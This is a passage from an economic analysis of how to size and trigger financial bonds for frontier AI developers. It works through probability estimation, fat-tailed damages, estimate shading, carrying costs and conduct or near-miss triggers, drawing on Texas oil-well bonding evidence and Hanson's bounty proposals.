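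Adding a second, independent argument lowers the stake much more than refining the first. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the stake drops from about $1 million to about $2,000. Independent arguments are hard to find, because two auditors who rely on the same test suite, or on the developer's own logs, can make the same mistake.

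### What a clean record proves

Evidence from experience would be better than argument, but a tiny probability needs a very long record. If something has a probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

If none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a bad reaction, the trial supports the claim that the rate is below 3/1,500, or 0.2%. Regulators would need 1,500 developer-years without a catastrophe to support the running case's 0.2% in the same way. Five developers operating for twenty years without one would provide 100 developer-years, which puts an upper bound of 3% on p and $30 billion on the stake. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take three million developer-years without a catastrophe.

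These figures are upper bounds. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess instead. After n trials without an event, it estimates the chance of one on the next trial as 1/(n + 2). A hundred clean developer-years give about 1%, or a stake of $9.8 billion, and no experience gives 50%. The rule assumes that, before any data, every value of p is equally likely, and with so little data the estimate mostly reflects that assumption.

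Both methods assume that every trial carries the same risk. Developer-years do not fit this assumption, because each new model can do things that the last one could not. The economist Charles Perrings proposed a two-part bond for activities with no precedent at all.

The event tree partly gets around the difficulty that nobody can run enough trials to measure a 0.2% catastrophe, because its separate steps have much larger probabilities. In the power-grid example, the chance that an attack gets past the defences was 10%, and about 30 realistic simulated attacks without a success would be enough to set an upper bound of 10%. This approach introduces model error, since the regulator now relies on the steps being the right ones and on simulated attacks resembling real ones. Ord and colleagues suggest a further check on the method that produced p. If it also predicts how often smaller accidents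 should happen, the regulator can compare that prediction with the actual count.

### When the answer depends on the ceiling

So far D has been fixed at $1 trillion. A regulator that wanted to cover every event above the $1 billion threshold in California's law would need the average cost of such events, and for some kinds of loss that average has no stable value.

The usual model for losses of this kind is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (L/x)^α, where L is the smallest loss counted and α sets how quickly that chance falls as x grows. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless the model has a ceiling, and then it depends on the ceiling. The table sets L at $1 billion and counts any loss above the ceiling as equal to it. The higher ceiling is $82 quadrillion, the Extinction Bounties site's figure for human extinction.

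| α | Average loss, ceiling of $1 trillion | Average loss, ceiling of $82 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 1 | $7.9 billion | $19 billion |
| 0.5 | $62 billion | $18 trillion |

With α at 1.5, the ceiling barely changes the stake. With α at 0.5 and a 1% yearly chance of an event that does more than $1 billion in damage, the stake is about $620 million under the lower ceiling and $181 billion under the higher one.

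Past losses can't show how large a loss could get. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that a tail with a remote upper limit looks almost the same as a tail with none over the observed range. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so average war deaths must be finite even where the records suggest otherwise. Taleb and Cirillo fit the tail to the observed losses, then use the known limit to convert the result back and recover what they call the shadow mean. Their method needs a good number of past losses, which we don't have for AI catastrophes. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds a limit similar to the 3/n rule: from N observations of a power-law loss, analysts generally cannot estimate the average of the worst cases when those cases have a probability below some constant divided by N. Financial regulators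 use this average, called expected shortfall, to measure risk. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) warns that expected shortfall can be infinite for such losses, which makes it hard to interpret as a capital reserve. It would be equally hard to interpret as the size of a stake.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that this trouble can arise even when the underlying losses are well behaved, if people have to learn the spread from a limited number of observations. The factor of 14 between mean and median assumed that the regulator knew σ. In Weitzman's model, the growth of a society's consumption follows a bell curve. If the society knows the curve's spread, the value it places on an extra unit of future consumption is finite and comes from a formula of the same exp(σ²/2) kind. If it has to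 infer the spread, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost identical in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the damage to welfare grows exponentially. The damage grows faster than the probability falls, so the value becomes infinite however many observations the society has.

Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he sets a minimum level of consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends on that value, which nobody knows.

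An expected-harm stake has the same weakness, even though it ignores people's aversion to risk. If the regulator models D as lognormal but has to estimate σ from data, the logarithm of D follows a Student-t distribution, so the mean of D is infinite. The probability p doesn't cause this problem because it can't exceed 1, but D has no upper limit unless the regulator sets one.

William Nordhaus disagreed with Weitzman about how often the theorem applies, concluding in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that its conditions do not fit a wide range of uncertain situations. One condition is that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he notes that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit. He also examined ten-year declines in output per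 person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found the tail too thin for the theorem to apply unless people are much more averse to risk than economists normally find. With a tail exponent of 3, below his main estimate of 4.2, the standard measure of risk aversion would have to be at least 4, whereas Weitzman considers 2 plausible.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, grants that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail. The result is a large finite number that depends on where and how the analyst cuts it. Later tests have not settled the dispute for climate change. Anthoff, in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, reports that two of three widely used climate-economy models do not support the theorem, while the third does when it discounts the future at a low rate. He also reports that a pooled analysis of published estimates does not reject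 the theorem.

For a stake, Weitzman's second point matters more than his theorem, because nobody proposes to collect an infinite bond. Nordhaus offers a practical test, in which officials write an earthquake building code first for events with a 1% yearly chance, then for 0.1%, then for 0.01%. Once including rarer earthquakes no longer changes the rules much, the officials can stop. A regulator could do the same with S by gradually raising the ceiling on D. If S levels off, the ceiling is a technical detail, but if S keeps rising, as in the bottom row of the table, the ceiling is a policy choice and the regulator should announce it as one. For AI there is no history of losses from which to estimate α, so a regulator could not show that S had leveled off. Nordhaus's evidence comes from wars, revolutions and collapsing commodity prices, and he lists "robotic enslavement" among the other possibilities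 that call for attention to the tail.

### Shading the estimate

Besides making honest errors, a developer has an incentive to report a low p, because a lower p means a smaller stake, and it knows the most about its system. In the running case, a developer that reports 0.02% instead of 0.2% cuts its stake from $2 billion to $200 million. If tying up the money costs one percentage point a year, that saves $18 million annually. A developer also hopes to find that its system is safe, so it could understate p without lying outright. Ord and colleagues describe this as expectation bias, the tendency of researchers to arrive at the answer they hoped for.

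A developer can also lower its stake by choosing its assessor. Suppose it asks five honest and independent firms for an estimate, each uncertain by a factor of ten, and files the lowest, which will typically be about one-fifteenth of the middle one. If the middle estimate gives a stake of $2 billion, the lowest gives roughly $140 million, and no one has made a false statement.

Regulators may not catch an understated probability by scoring the forecasts afterwards, the way forecasting tournaments do. If the true probability is 0.2% a year and developers report 0.02%, there is an 82% chance that 100 developer-years pass without a catastrophe, in which case the false figure scores better than the true one would have.

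Statisticians have scoring rules under which honest forecasters do best on average, but for rare events that average depends almost entirely on what happens after a catastrophe. One such rule charges forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what occurred. To outweigh the $18 million a year, this rule would have to charge a developer that reported 0.02% about $15 billion more after a catastrophe than one that reported 0.2%. The difference is more than seven times the $2 billion stake, and it would fall due when the developer was probably bankrupt.

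The regulator therefore has to deal with shading before it sets the stake. It can choose the assessors itself, pay them from a common fund and require the developer to file every estimate it commissioned. The ban on false statements in the two state laws would help little, because a lawyer would struggle to prove that an estimate of 0.02% was false.

### Can anyone set p at all?

A sceptic may say that sizing a bond this way is hopeless because no one can calculate the probability of an unprecedented event, experts' estimates differ by factors of hundreds, and both sides will hire people to argue for a higher or lower figure once billions of dollars depend on it.

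Weil answers a version of this objection to his proposal for punitive damages after a near miss. He argues that any programme to reduce AI risk, whether through regulation, subsidies or philanthropy, relies at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is, because otherwise no one could judge whether the measures were worth their cost. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and when a decision is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options.

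The reply is right that nobody can avoid estimating p, but setting a stake requires a more precise estimate than most other policies do. A rough estimate is often enough to settle a yes-or-no question, but not to size a bond. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and halves the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worth buying whenever p is above 0.01%, so two officials who put p at 0.02% and 2% would both vote for it. But they would set stakes of $200 million and $20 billion.

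Weil's second reply works against bonds. He says a jury awarding damages is better placed than a regulator because it can learn from how a particular system failed. A regulator sizing a stake has to act before any failure, from what he calls a poorer epistemic position. Estimating p is therefore easier to justify after a near miss than in advance. An advance stake is easier to defend if the regulator treats the first figure as provisional and revises it.

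### Setting the number

A workable procedure starts with a range for the probability. In the running case, an assessor might report a median of 0.2% and a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between about 0.07% and 0.6%, a factor of three either way. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "blue" team try to estimate the risk objectively and a "red" team try to show there is a danger, and that the two then criticise each other's work in several rounds. The regulator could treat a persistent gap between the teams' findings as a measure of the uncertainty, which would make it harder for a developer to get a low stake by reporting a falsely narrow range.

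The regulator then converts the range into a mean, here 0.37%, and publishes the shape of distribution it used.

Next the regulator adds an allowance for model error. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the assessment is seriously flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.37% plus 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.43%, and the stake is $4.3 billion. The second term also sets a minimum stake. Even if the developer claimed a probability of one in a billion, it would still owe 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. Ord and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, then the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they see no good argument for a figure that low. The 10% and 1% used to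 set the minimum stake are judgements too. The regulator should set them for the whole industry and lower them for one developer only when a separate team reaches a similar p by a different route.

The rules for revising the stake should be written down before the first stake is posted, because afterwards each side will know which reading of the evidence suits it. For example, the two assessors who put p at 0.02% and 2% might agree in advance that a near miss has a 5% chance of occurring in a year if the first is right and a 50% chance if the second is. The stake starts at $10.1 billion. After a near miss, the second assessor's estimate becomes ten times as likely as the first's, and the stake rises to $18.2 billion if the system stays in use. After a year without a near miss, the stake falls to $7 billion instead. Further quiet years would lower it more, but only while the developer is running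 much the same system. When the developer releases a more capable model, the regulator should give the earlier record less weight, perhaps returning to the starting odds.

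## Testing deterrence when the stake is lost only if the catastrophe happens

Even if the regulator estimates both the probability and the damage correctly, the $2 billion stake might not change the developer's behavior, because the developer loses it only if the catastrophe happens, and the chance of that is just 0.2% a year.

### The probability counts twice

Anyone who posts a stake of size S under an outcome trigger expects to forfeit p × S a year on average. An expected-harm stake already has p inside S, so

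expected forfeiture = p × S = p × (p × D) = p² × D

In the running case, the expected forfeiture is $4 million a year, against an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer always bears a fraction p of the expected harm, which here is one five-hundredth. If p were 10%, the stake would be $100 billion and the developer would bear a tenth of the expected harm. If p were 0.01%, the stake would be $100 million and the expected forfeiture only $10,000 a year.

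Forfeiture alone makes the developer bear the whole expected harm only if p × S equals p × D, so the stake S must equal the damage D. Because p cancels out, a regulator setting a full-loss bond does not need to know the probability. The developer applies its own, better-informed estimate to the money it has at risk. With an expected-harm stake, the regulator does need to know p, because the size of the stake depends on it. A developer that understates p tenfold, and so posts only $200 million, expects to forfeit $400,000 a year.

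The model in Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) shows what a small stake does to safety spending. A person who might cause harm h, and who owns assets y, chooses the level of care x that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here p(x) is the probability of harm, which falls as care x rises, and min(y, h) is the smaller of his assets y and the harm h, because he cannot pay more than he has. The socially optimal level of care instead minimises x + p(x) × h. For a developer with nothing to lose except its stake, S replaces min(y, h). Such a developer spends an extra dollar on safety only if that cuts its expected forfeiture by at least a dollar. Since S is one five-hundredth of D, it rejects every precaution that prevents less than $500 of expected harm per dollar. It takes as much care as it would if the worst possible accident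 cost $2 billion.

### The cost of tying up the money

Forfeiture is the smaller part of what the stake costs. Suppose the developer could earn 9% a year by investing the money in its business, and the escrow account pays 4%. The carrying cost is then 5% a year, or $100 million on $2 billion. Writing r for this rate, the total yearly cost of a stake is

p × S + r × S = (p + r) × S

which comes to $104 million. The carrying cost is 25 times the expected forfeiture, and the two would be equal only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were as high as 5%. For any small p, then, an expected-harm stake works mostly as a tax, and a weak one. In the running case the developer pays 5.2 cents for each dollar of expected harm.

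Costanza and Cornwell made the usual case for refundable bonds, that the polluter gives up little interest. Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley reach a related result for mining in *Leaving your tailings behind* (2020), which compares a cash bond for cleaning up waste with a simple legal duty to clean up. If the bond earns appropriate interest and carries no service charges, it makes no difference to a firm that cannot go bankrupt. They add that real bonds often pay little or no interest and come with fees, which makes them more expensive. Low carrying costs are harmless when the bond covers the full loss, as theirs does. But in the running case, where the stake is only the expected harm, paying the developer a full market return would remove 96% of the incentive.

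A regulator could instead make the stake big enough for its total yearly cost to equal the expected harm. That requires (p + r) × S = p × D, so

S = (p × D) / (p + r) = $2 billion / 0.052 ≈ $38.5 billion

The developer would expect to forfeit $77 million a year and would give up $1.92 billion in returns, for a total of $2 billion. The stake is 19 times what the formula p × D gives, but still far below the full loss.

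The larger stake corrects the decision to deploy. Suppose a system would earn its developer $500 million a year after all other costs but cause $2 billion a year in expected harm. If no one else gained from it, society would be better off without it. A developer with a $2 billion stake would deploy anyway, because its expected loss from the stake is only $104 million a year. With a $38.5 billion stake, deploying would bring an expected net loss of $1.5 billion a year, so the developer would not deploy.

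The $38.5 billion figure assumes a carrying cost r of 5%, but the developer knows r better than the regulator does. The right stake would be $167 billion at a carrying cost of 1% and about $20 billion at 10%, so a developer has a reason to claim that capital is scarce and expensive. If the regulator accepts 5% when the true figure is 2%, the $38.5 billion stake costs the developer about $850 million a year, less than half of the expected harm.

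A bond also causes a loss to society that a tax would not. A $2 billion tax moves money from the developer to the government, which can spend it. Much of the bond's $1.92 billion carrying cost may be profit that nobody earns, because the money sits in safe assets when the developer could have put it to better use.

### A precaution that costs $200 million

Deciding whether to deploy is different from deciding how carefully to do it. Suppose the developer could cut p from 0.2% to 0.1% by spending $200 million a year on better monitoring. Expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, a net gain to society of $800 million.

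With a fixed stake of $2 billion, the precaution lowers the expected forfeiture from $4 million to $2 million and does not change the carrying cost. Taking it would save the developer only $2 million, so the developer skips it.

The regulator could reset the stake to match the lower risk. The new stake would be $1 billion, with an expected forfeiture of $1 million and a carrying cost of $50 million. The developer's yearly cost falls from $104 million to $51 million, a saving of $53 million, and it still skips the precaution. The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If a precaution lowers the probability from p to p′ and the regulator resets the stake, then

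developer's saving = (p + p′ + r) × society's saving

The bracketed term here is 5.3%. It would have to reach 20% to make the $200 million worth spending, which requires a carrying cost of nearly 20% a year when p is tiny.

The table compares these results with other arrangements. It assumes a carrying cost of 5%, and leaves out the $200 million itself.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost at p = 0.2% | Yearly cost at p = 0.1% | Developer's saving |
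|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion stake, fixed | $104 million | $102 million | $2 million |
| Stake reset to p × D | $104 million | $51 million | $53 million |
| $38.5 billion stake, fixed | $2 billion | $1.96 billion | $38 million |
| Larger stake, reset so that its cost equals expected harm | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Non-refundable charge of p × D | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
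| Full-loss bond of $1 trillion, fixed | $52 billion | $51 billion | $1 billion |

A fixed stake of $38.5 billion keeps the right systems off the market but does almost nothing to make the remaining ones safer, because the developer pays nearly all of the stake's cost whether or not it is careful. Under a non-refundable charge of p × D, the developer is $800 million better off if it takes the precaution. The $38.5 billion stake also makes the precaution worthwhile if the regulator lowers it to $19.6 billion once p has halved. The full-loss bond gives the right incentive for care too, but any carrying cost makes deployment far too expensive. At a 5% carrying cost, the developer would need to earn more than $52 billion a year from a system that does $2 billion of expected harm.

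Both the charge and the reset stakes work only if the regulator notices that the risk has fallen. If it doesn't, the charge stays at $2 billion and the developer saves nothing. Shavell finds the same weakness in compulsory insurance. Someone with $100,000 in assets and no insurance saves an expected $100 by lowering the chance of a $1 million accident by 0.1 percentage points. If he has $500,000 of insurance and the insurer can see how careful he is, his premium falls by $500. If the insurer can't see this, the insurance generally weakens his incentive to take care.

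In many cases, a regulator that can verify the effect of better monitoring should simply order the developer to install it. Shavell's model rules this out by assuming that the state cannot observe care. A charge would still help where the regulator can measure the overall risk but the developer knows the cheapest way to reduce it.

The case for the reset stake is slightly stronger if the $200 million is a one-off expense. Savings of $53 million a year would pay it back within four years, ignoring interest, if the improvement lasted that long. A developer that replaces its models every few months could not count on this.

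### What the developer would lose anyway

So far the stake has been the only thing the developer could lose. A developer that caused a $1 trillion disaster would also face lawsuits, but it would almost certainly be judgment-proof. If it had $50 billion in assets, its expected liability would be 0.2% of that, or $100 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. Monitoring would reduce that liability by $50 million but cost $200 million, so the developer would skip it even without any legal protection. Monitoring would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $200 billion in assets.

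Suppose the regulator makes this developer post $2 billion out of its $50 billion. If the catastrophe happens, the developer loses $50 billion, as it would have without the stake. The stake therefore adds a carrying cost but doesn't raise the developer's expected loss from a catastrophe. Shavell makes the same point about minimum asset requirements, which change who takes part in a dangerous activity but not how careful the participants are. The stake would add to the money at risk only if the developer raised another $2 billion from investors, and even then the expected loss would rise by only $4 million a year.

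Shavell's 1986 article shows how care depends on wealth. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any harm he causes, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, where he pays only if he took too little care, he starts taking the right amount at a lower level of wealth, because doing so frees him from liability. Under such a rule, the developer in the running case would buy the monitoring once it had $100 billion in assets, half of what strict liability requires. If the developer likewise forfeited its stake only when the catastrophe happened and it had skipped the precaution, its saving from taking the precaution would rise from $2 million to $4 million, which is still far too little.

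Developers will not close the gap by buying insurance voluntarily either. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. For the developer with $50 billion, full cover at a fair price would cost $2 billion a year, and 95% of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer whose assets are worth less than the possible harm buys no cover.

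A stake adds more deterrence when the party liable for the harm has few assets. A parent company worth $50 billion might put a dangerous model in a subsidiary that owns $10 million. If courts respect the separation, the group risks little more than the $10 million, and its expected liability is $20,000 a year. Requiring a $2 billion stake forces the parent to put its own money into the subsidiary and raises the expected loss about 200-fold, to roughly $4 million a year, which is still 500 times less than the expected harm. An AI agent with no assets is an extreme case, because a court could collect nothing from it. A stake would be the only money it could lose, and someone else would have to supply the funds.

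The mining model by Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley supports this division. In the model, a bond doesn't change a solvent firm's choices. A firm that can declare bankruptcy produces too much waste without a bond and leaves the cleanup to the government, but with a bond it acts exactly as the solvent firm would. However, the bond in the model always equals the full cost of cleaning up the mine if it closed that day, and a bond covering 0.2% of that cost would not have the same effect.

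### Texas oil and gas

Texas provides evidence that bonds can change the behaviour of firms that would otherwise abandon their obligations. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to carry a bond or similar insurance against environmental costs they could not pay themselves. Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Most producers were very small. According to the online appendix, four-fifths had yearly revenue below about $1.05 million in 2010 dollars, and a fifth took in less than $27,000.

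Texas phased in its universal bond requirement over a year, which gave Boomhower an unusually clean comparison. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, assigns each firm a month in which to renew its annual licence. The requirement took effect in March 2002 and applied to each firm at its next renewal, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not need one yet. He found no sign that firms had manipulated their renewal dates, and no significant difference in average output between the groups. He also compared Texas with Louisiana to check whether a national change in the industry explained the results.

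Many small firms shut down when Texas phased in the rule. The exit rate among all producers was 14.9% that year, compared with 7% to 9% a year between 1998 and 2001. Among the smallest fifth it was 28.3%, up from 16.5% the year before, while among the largest fifth it was 7.1%, almost unchanged. In Boomhower's main estimates, the bond requirement accounts for 5 to 7 percentage points of the overall exit rate, and the comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5% when they became subject to the rule.

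Environmental outcomes also improved. Orphan wells, whose owners have gone without sealing them, can pollute groundwater and leak methane. Firms that shut down before the rule left about 0.08 orphan wells per lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 for firms that shut down afterwards. The total fell from about 16 orphan wells a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, or uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% in the Texas figures alone and by 51% after Boomhower adjusted for Louisiana. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits because it compares the periods before and after June 2001 and does not use the staggered renewals. Other Texas rule changes in those two years were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely to explain these declines.

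Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, and that the small firms with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of their production passed to larger firms with better records. Violations by large drillers barely changed, which fits the theory, since a firm that could pay for its own damage already had a reason to avoid it.

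What matters is a firm's assets relative to the harm it could cause, so a frontier AI developer with $50 billion that could cause $1 trillion of damage is, despite its size, in the same position as a small driller with $50,000 that could cause $1 million. The Texas results are therefore relevant to AI. Boomhower told UCSD Economics that rules of this kind are "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries". Boyd (2002) reviewed American bonding rules in *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations* and concluded that they significantly improve deterrence and the recovery of costs, although they could be better designed.

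The Texas bonds were small. A surety broker's page, *Texas Oil and Gas Operations Blanket Performance Bond*, lists the required amount as $25,000 for an operator with fewer than 10 wells. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. At those prices, $25,000 would cover between 1.5% and 14% of the bill for an operator with nine wells. A supporter of expected-harm stakes might take this as proof that a stake worth a small fraction of the harm is enough.

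But the probability of losing the money is very different. Every well eventually needs sealing, and a driller that abandons its wells can expect to lose its bond, so a $25,000 bond costs it about $25,000. If Texas had taken the money only after an accident with a 0.2% yearly chance, the driller's expected loss would have been $50 a year. The Texas rule is closer to a conduct trigger than to an outcome trigger, so Boomhower's results provide little support for a stake that the developer loses only in a catastrophe. They do suggest that an outside insurer's judgement of each firm adds something that a cash deposit would not.

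Texas has not solved the problem of orphan wells either. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, reports that the cost of dealing with them has reached a record $202 million. A large firm can avoid these costs by selling its old wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. According to the NBER summary, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years after a sale than wells that had not changed hands, and the gap was widest for wells that went to small firms. An AI developer could do something similar by licensing a risky model to a company with nothing to lose. A regulator can guard against this by attaching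 the stake to the model, so that the first developer gets its money back only after the new operator has replaced the original stake.

### When no one is left to collect

Holding the money in advance helps with some of the harms that Weil calls "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AI safety podcast interview. If a disaster killed a million people, for example, the developer would go bankrupt, but courts and banks would still function, so an independent custodian already holding the $2 billion could pay it out.

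The custodian is much less useful if the disaster disables the courts, because someone has to decide whether the trigger condition has been met and whether this developer's system was responsible. Either decision could take years even in normal times, and a developer that expects to win the dispute half the time will treat its $4 million expected forfeiture as $2 million. A developer that gets its stake back at the end of each year may also have recovered the original stake before the harm occurs. For example, someone could steal a model this year and use it in an attack three years later.

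Extinction removes the threat completely. The developer's owners and employees would be dead, and forfeiting the money would take nothing further from them. Fear of dying might still make them careful, but they have that reason without a stake. The expected forfeiture should therefore count only the catastrophes that leave someone able to collect and someone able to regret the loss:

expected forfeiture = (p − q) × S

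where q is the probability of a catastrophe that leaves neither.

If a regulator includes extinction in its damage estimate, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction adds $82 billion to the stake, according to the figures in Extinction Bounties. The developer's expected forfeiture from extinction is still zero, because no one would be there to take the money, but its carrying cost rises by $4.1 billion a year. Halving the risk of extinction would save the developer about $2 billion a year if the regulator revised the stake, and nothing if it never did. All of that incentive comes from the yearly assessment and the cost of tying up the money, so a non-refundable charge could provide it without locking up $82 billion.

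## Testing deterrence when the stake is lost for a violation or a near miss

With an outcome trigger, the developer's expected loss shrinks with the square of p. A conduct trigger avoids this, because a developer that skips a required test can lose its stake even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

### Stopping a violation or pricing it

Let a be the chance that a violator forfeits and b the chance that a compliant developer forfeits by mistake. A violator gains G and expects to lose a × S. A compliant developer expects to lose b × S. Complying pays at least as well when a × S − G is no smaller than b × S, so

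S ≥ G / (a − b)

The denominator is the detection gap. Neither p nor D appears in the formula, so the same stake deters the violation whether it endangers one warehouse or a whole country. The carrying cost also drops out, because the developer ties up the money whether or not it complies.

The condition also applies outside AI. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies landowners who earn credits for the carbon stored in their soil. Measurements usually show more carbon when soil is dry, so a landowner can cheat by drying the site beforehand. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the landowner's collateral would have to be 4.1 times the gain from cheating if the chance of detection is about 29%, and 36.8 times if it is about 8%. If cheating does not make an alarm more likely, no finite stake deters it.

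A regulator might instead want the violator to bear the risk it adds. If breaking the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by Δp, the added expected harm is Δp × D. The violator bears all of it when (a − b) × S equals Δp × D, so

S = (Δp × D) / (a − b)

Facing this stake, a developer breaks the rule only if it gains more than the harm it expects to add.

A regulator that wants to stop the violation has to know G, which it can estimate from sales figures and the length of the delay. Pricing the violation requires Δp and D, and estimates of small probabilities can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the added harm exceeds the gain, the pricing stake is larger and also stops the violation. If the gain is greater, only the stopping stake stops it, and a regulator that trusted its own estimate of the harm would let the developer go ahead. Few regulators should trust such an estimate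 that far, so it is safer to compute both stakes and require the larger.

### Skipping a test worth $500 million

Suppose a safety test delays a product by two months. Skipping it earns the developer $500 million and raises the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. The added expected harm is $1 billion, twice the gain. The table shows the two stakes at several levels of enforcement, and how much a developer that ran the test would still expect to lose through wrongful forfeiture.

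| Violator forfeits | Compliant developer forfeits | Stake that stops the violation | Stake that prices the added risk | Compliant developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $500 million | $1 billion | None |
| 50% | 5% | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion | $56 million or $111 million |
| 10% | 1% | $5.6 billion | $11.1 billion | $56 million or $111 million |
| 10% | 5% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $500 million or $1 billion |

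The expected wrongful loss is the same in the second and third rows because in both a violator is ten times as likely to forfeit as an honest developer. The loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio. It equals the gain from cheating (or the added harm, for the pricing stake) divided by the ratio minus one. In the last row the ratio is two, so an honest developer expects to lose as much as a cheat would have gained.

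The third row is still much worse for honest developers than the second, because they must tie up five times as much money. At a carrying cost of 5%, the $2.2 billion stake costs $111 million a year and the $11.1 billion stake costs $556 million. Poor detection therefore burdens honest developers even when the regulator rarely makes false accusations.

The first row shows that probability times damage is the right size for a stake when the probability is the risk that the violation adds, violators are certain to forfeit, and compliant developers never forfeit. Under the Texas drilling bonds, forfeiture by violators was fairly close to certain.

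In the running case, the $2 billion stake is based on the total risk of 0.2%, half of which would remain even if the developer ran the test. The stake can still deter a violation. With the enforcement in the second row, a violator expects to lose $900 million more than a compliant developer. That is enough to stop a violation worth $500 million to the developer, though a little less than the $1 billion in added harm. With the enforcement in the third row, the difference is $180 million, so the developer skips the test.

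### Fines and bounties

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar formula for crime in general on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His post *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* proposes changing how society detects, prosecutes and punishes crimes, but not which acts are crimes. Each person would have an insurer that pays any fine, and private bounty hunters would catch offenders for a reward. Another post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, sets the fine at the social harm from one more crime divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the costs of enforcement.

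Without those costs, the fine for skipping the test would be $2 billion if the regulator catches half of all violators and $10 billion if it catches a tenth. Both are 10% below the pricing stakes in the table because Hanson's formula ignores wrongful convictions. A 5% chance of paying $2 billion despite doing nothing wrong reduces a developer's incentive to comply by $100 million.

Bounties could also raise the chance of detection, which the formulas so far have taken as given. Raising it from 10% to 50% would cut the stakes about fivefold. But rewarding convictions also encourages weak accusations. If false forfeits rose from 1% to 41% at the same time, the gap between the two rates would still be nine points, and the stake would be no smaller.

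Extinction Bounties applies Hanson's formula to AI but concedes that the resulting fines are too large to impose. It suggests a much smaller fine, perhaps $1 million, for each person caught developing frontier AI, which bounty hunters could claim again for every further day of work. It argues that a modest fine is enough to deter people who can do this work because they have many other good careers open to them.

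This bases the fine on the gain instead of the harm, as in the stopping condition. If a frontier job paid $1 million a year more than a researcher's next best offer, and the detection gap were 45%, a yearly fine of $2.2 million would be enough to deter the researcher. But an employer could reimburse the fine, which would then have to be based on the employer's gain. The site anticipates this and proposes no grace period between fines, so that nobody can pay once and then work for months. A company with 500 staff would owe $500 million a day, as much as the whole gain from skipping the test. A regulator could apply the same idea to a stake by taking an instalment for every day that an uncertified system stays in use.

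### What a near miss should cost

Near misses can happen to developers that have broken no rule, so a stake with a near-miss trigger works differently. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are m near misses, and that safety work reduces both in the same proportion. A developer with a catastrophe probability of p then expects m × p near misses a year. If it forfeits S each time, it bears the whole expected harm when m × p × S equals p × D, which means

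S = D / m

The probability cancels out, so the regulator needs only the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. With 500 near misses for each $1 trillion catastrophe, the stake is $2 billion, the same as the expected-harm stake, because a developer with a 0.2% risk would have about one near miss a year. If there were only 50 near misses for each catastrophe, the stake would have to be $20 billion.

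That is the figure in the last row of the table, where skipping the test doubles the chance of forfeiture from 5% to 10%. The compliant developer's expected loss of $1 billion a year is no longer wrongful, because it equals the harm the developer still expects to cause at a risk of 0.1%. But nobody has a reliable value of m for AI, and m may differ greatly between kinds of accident.

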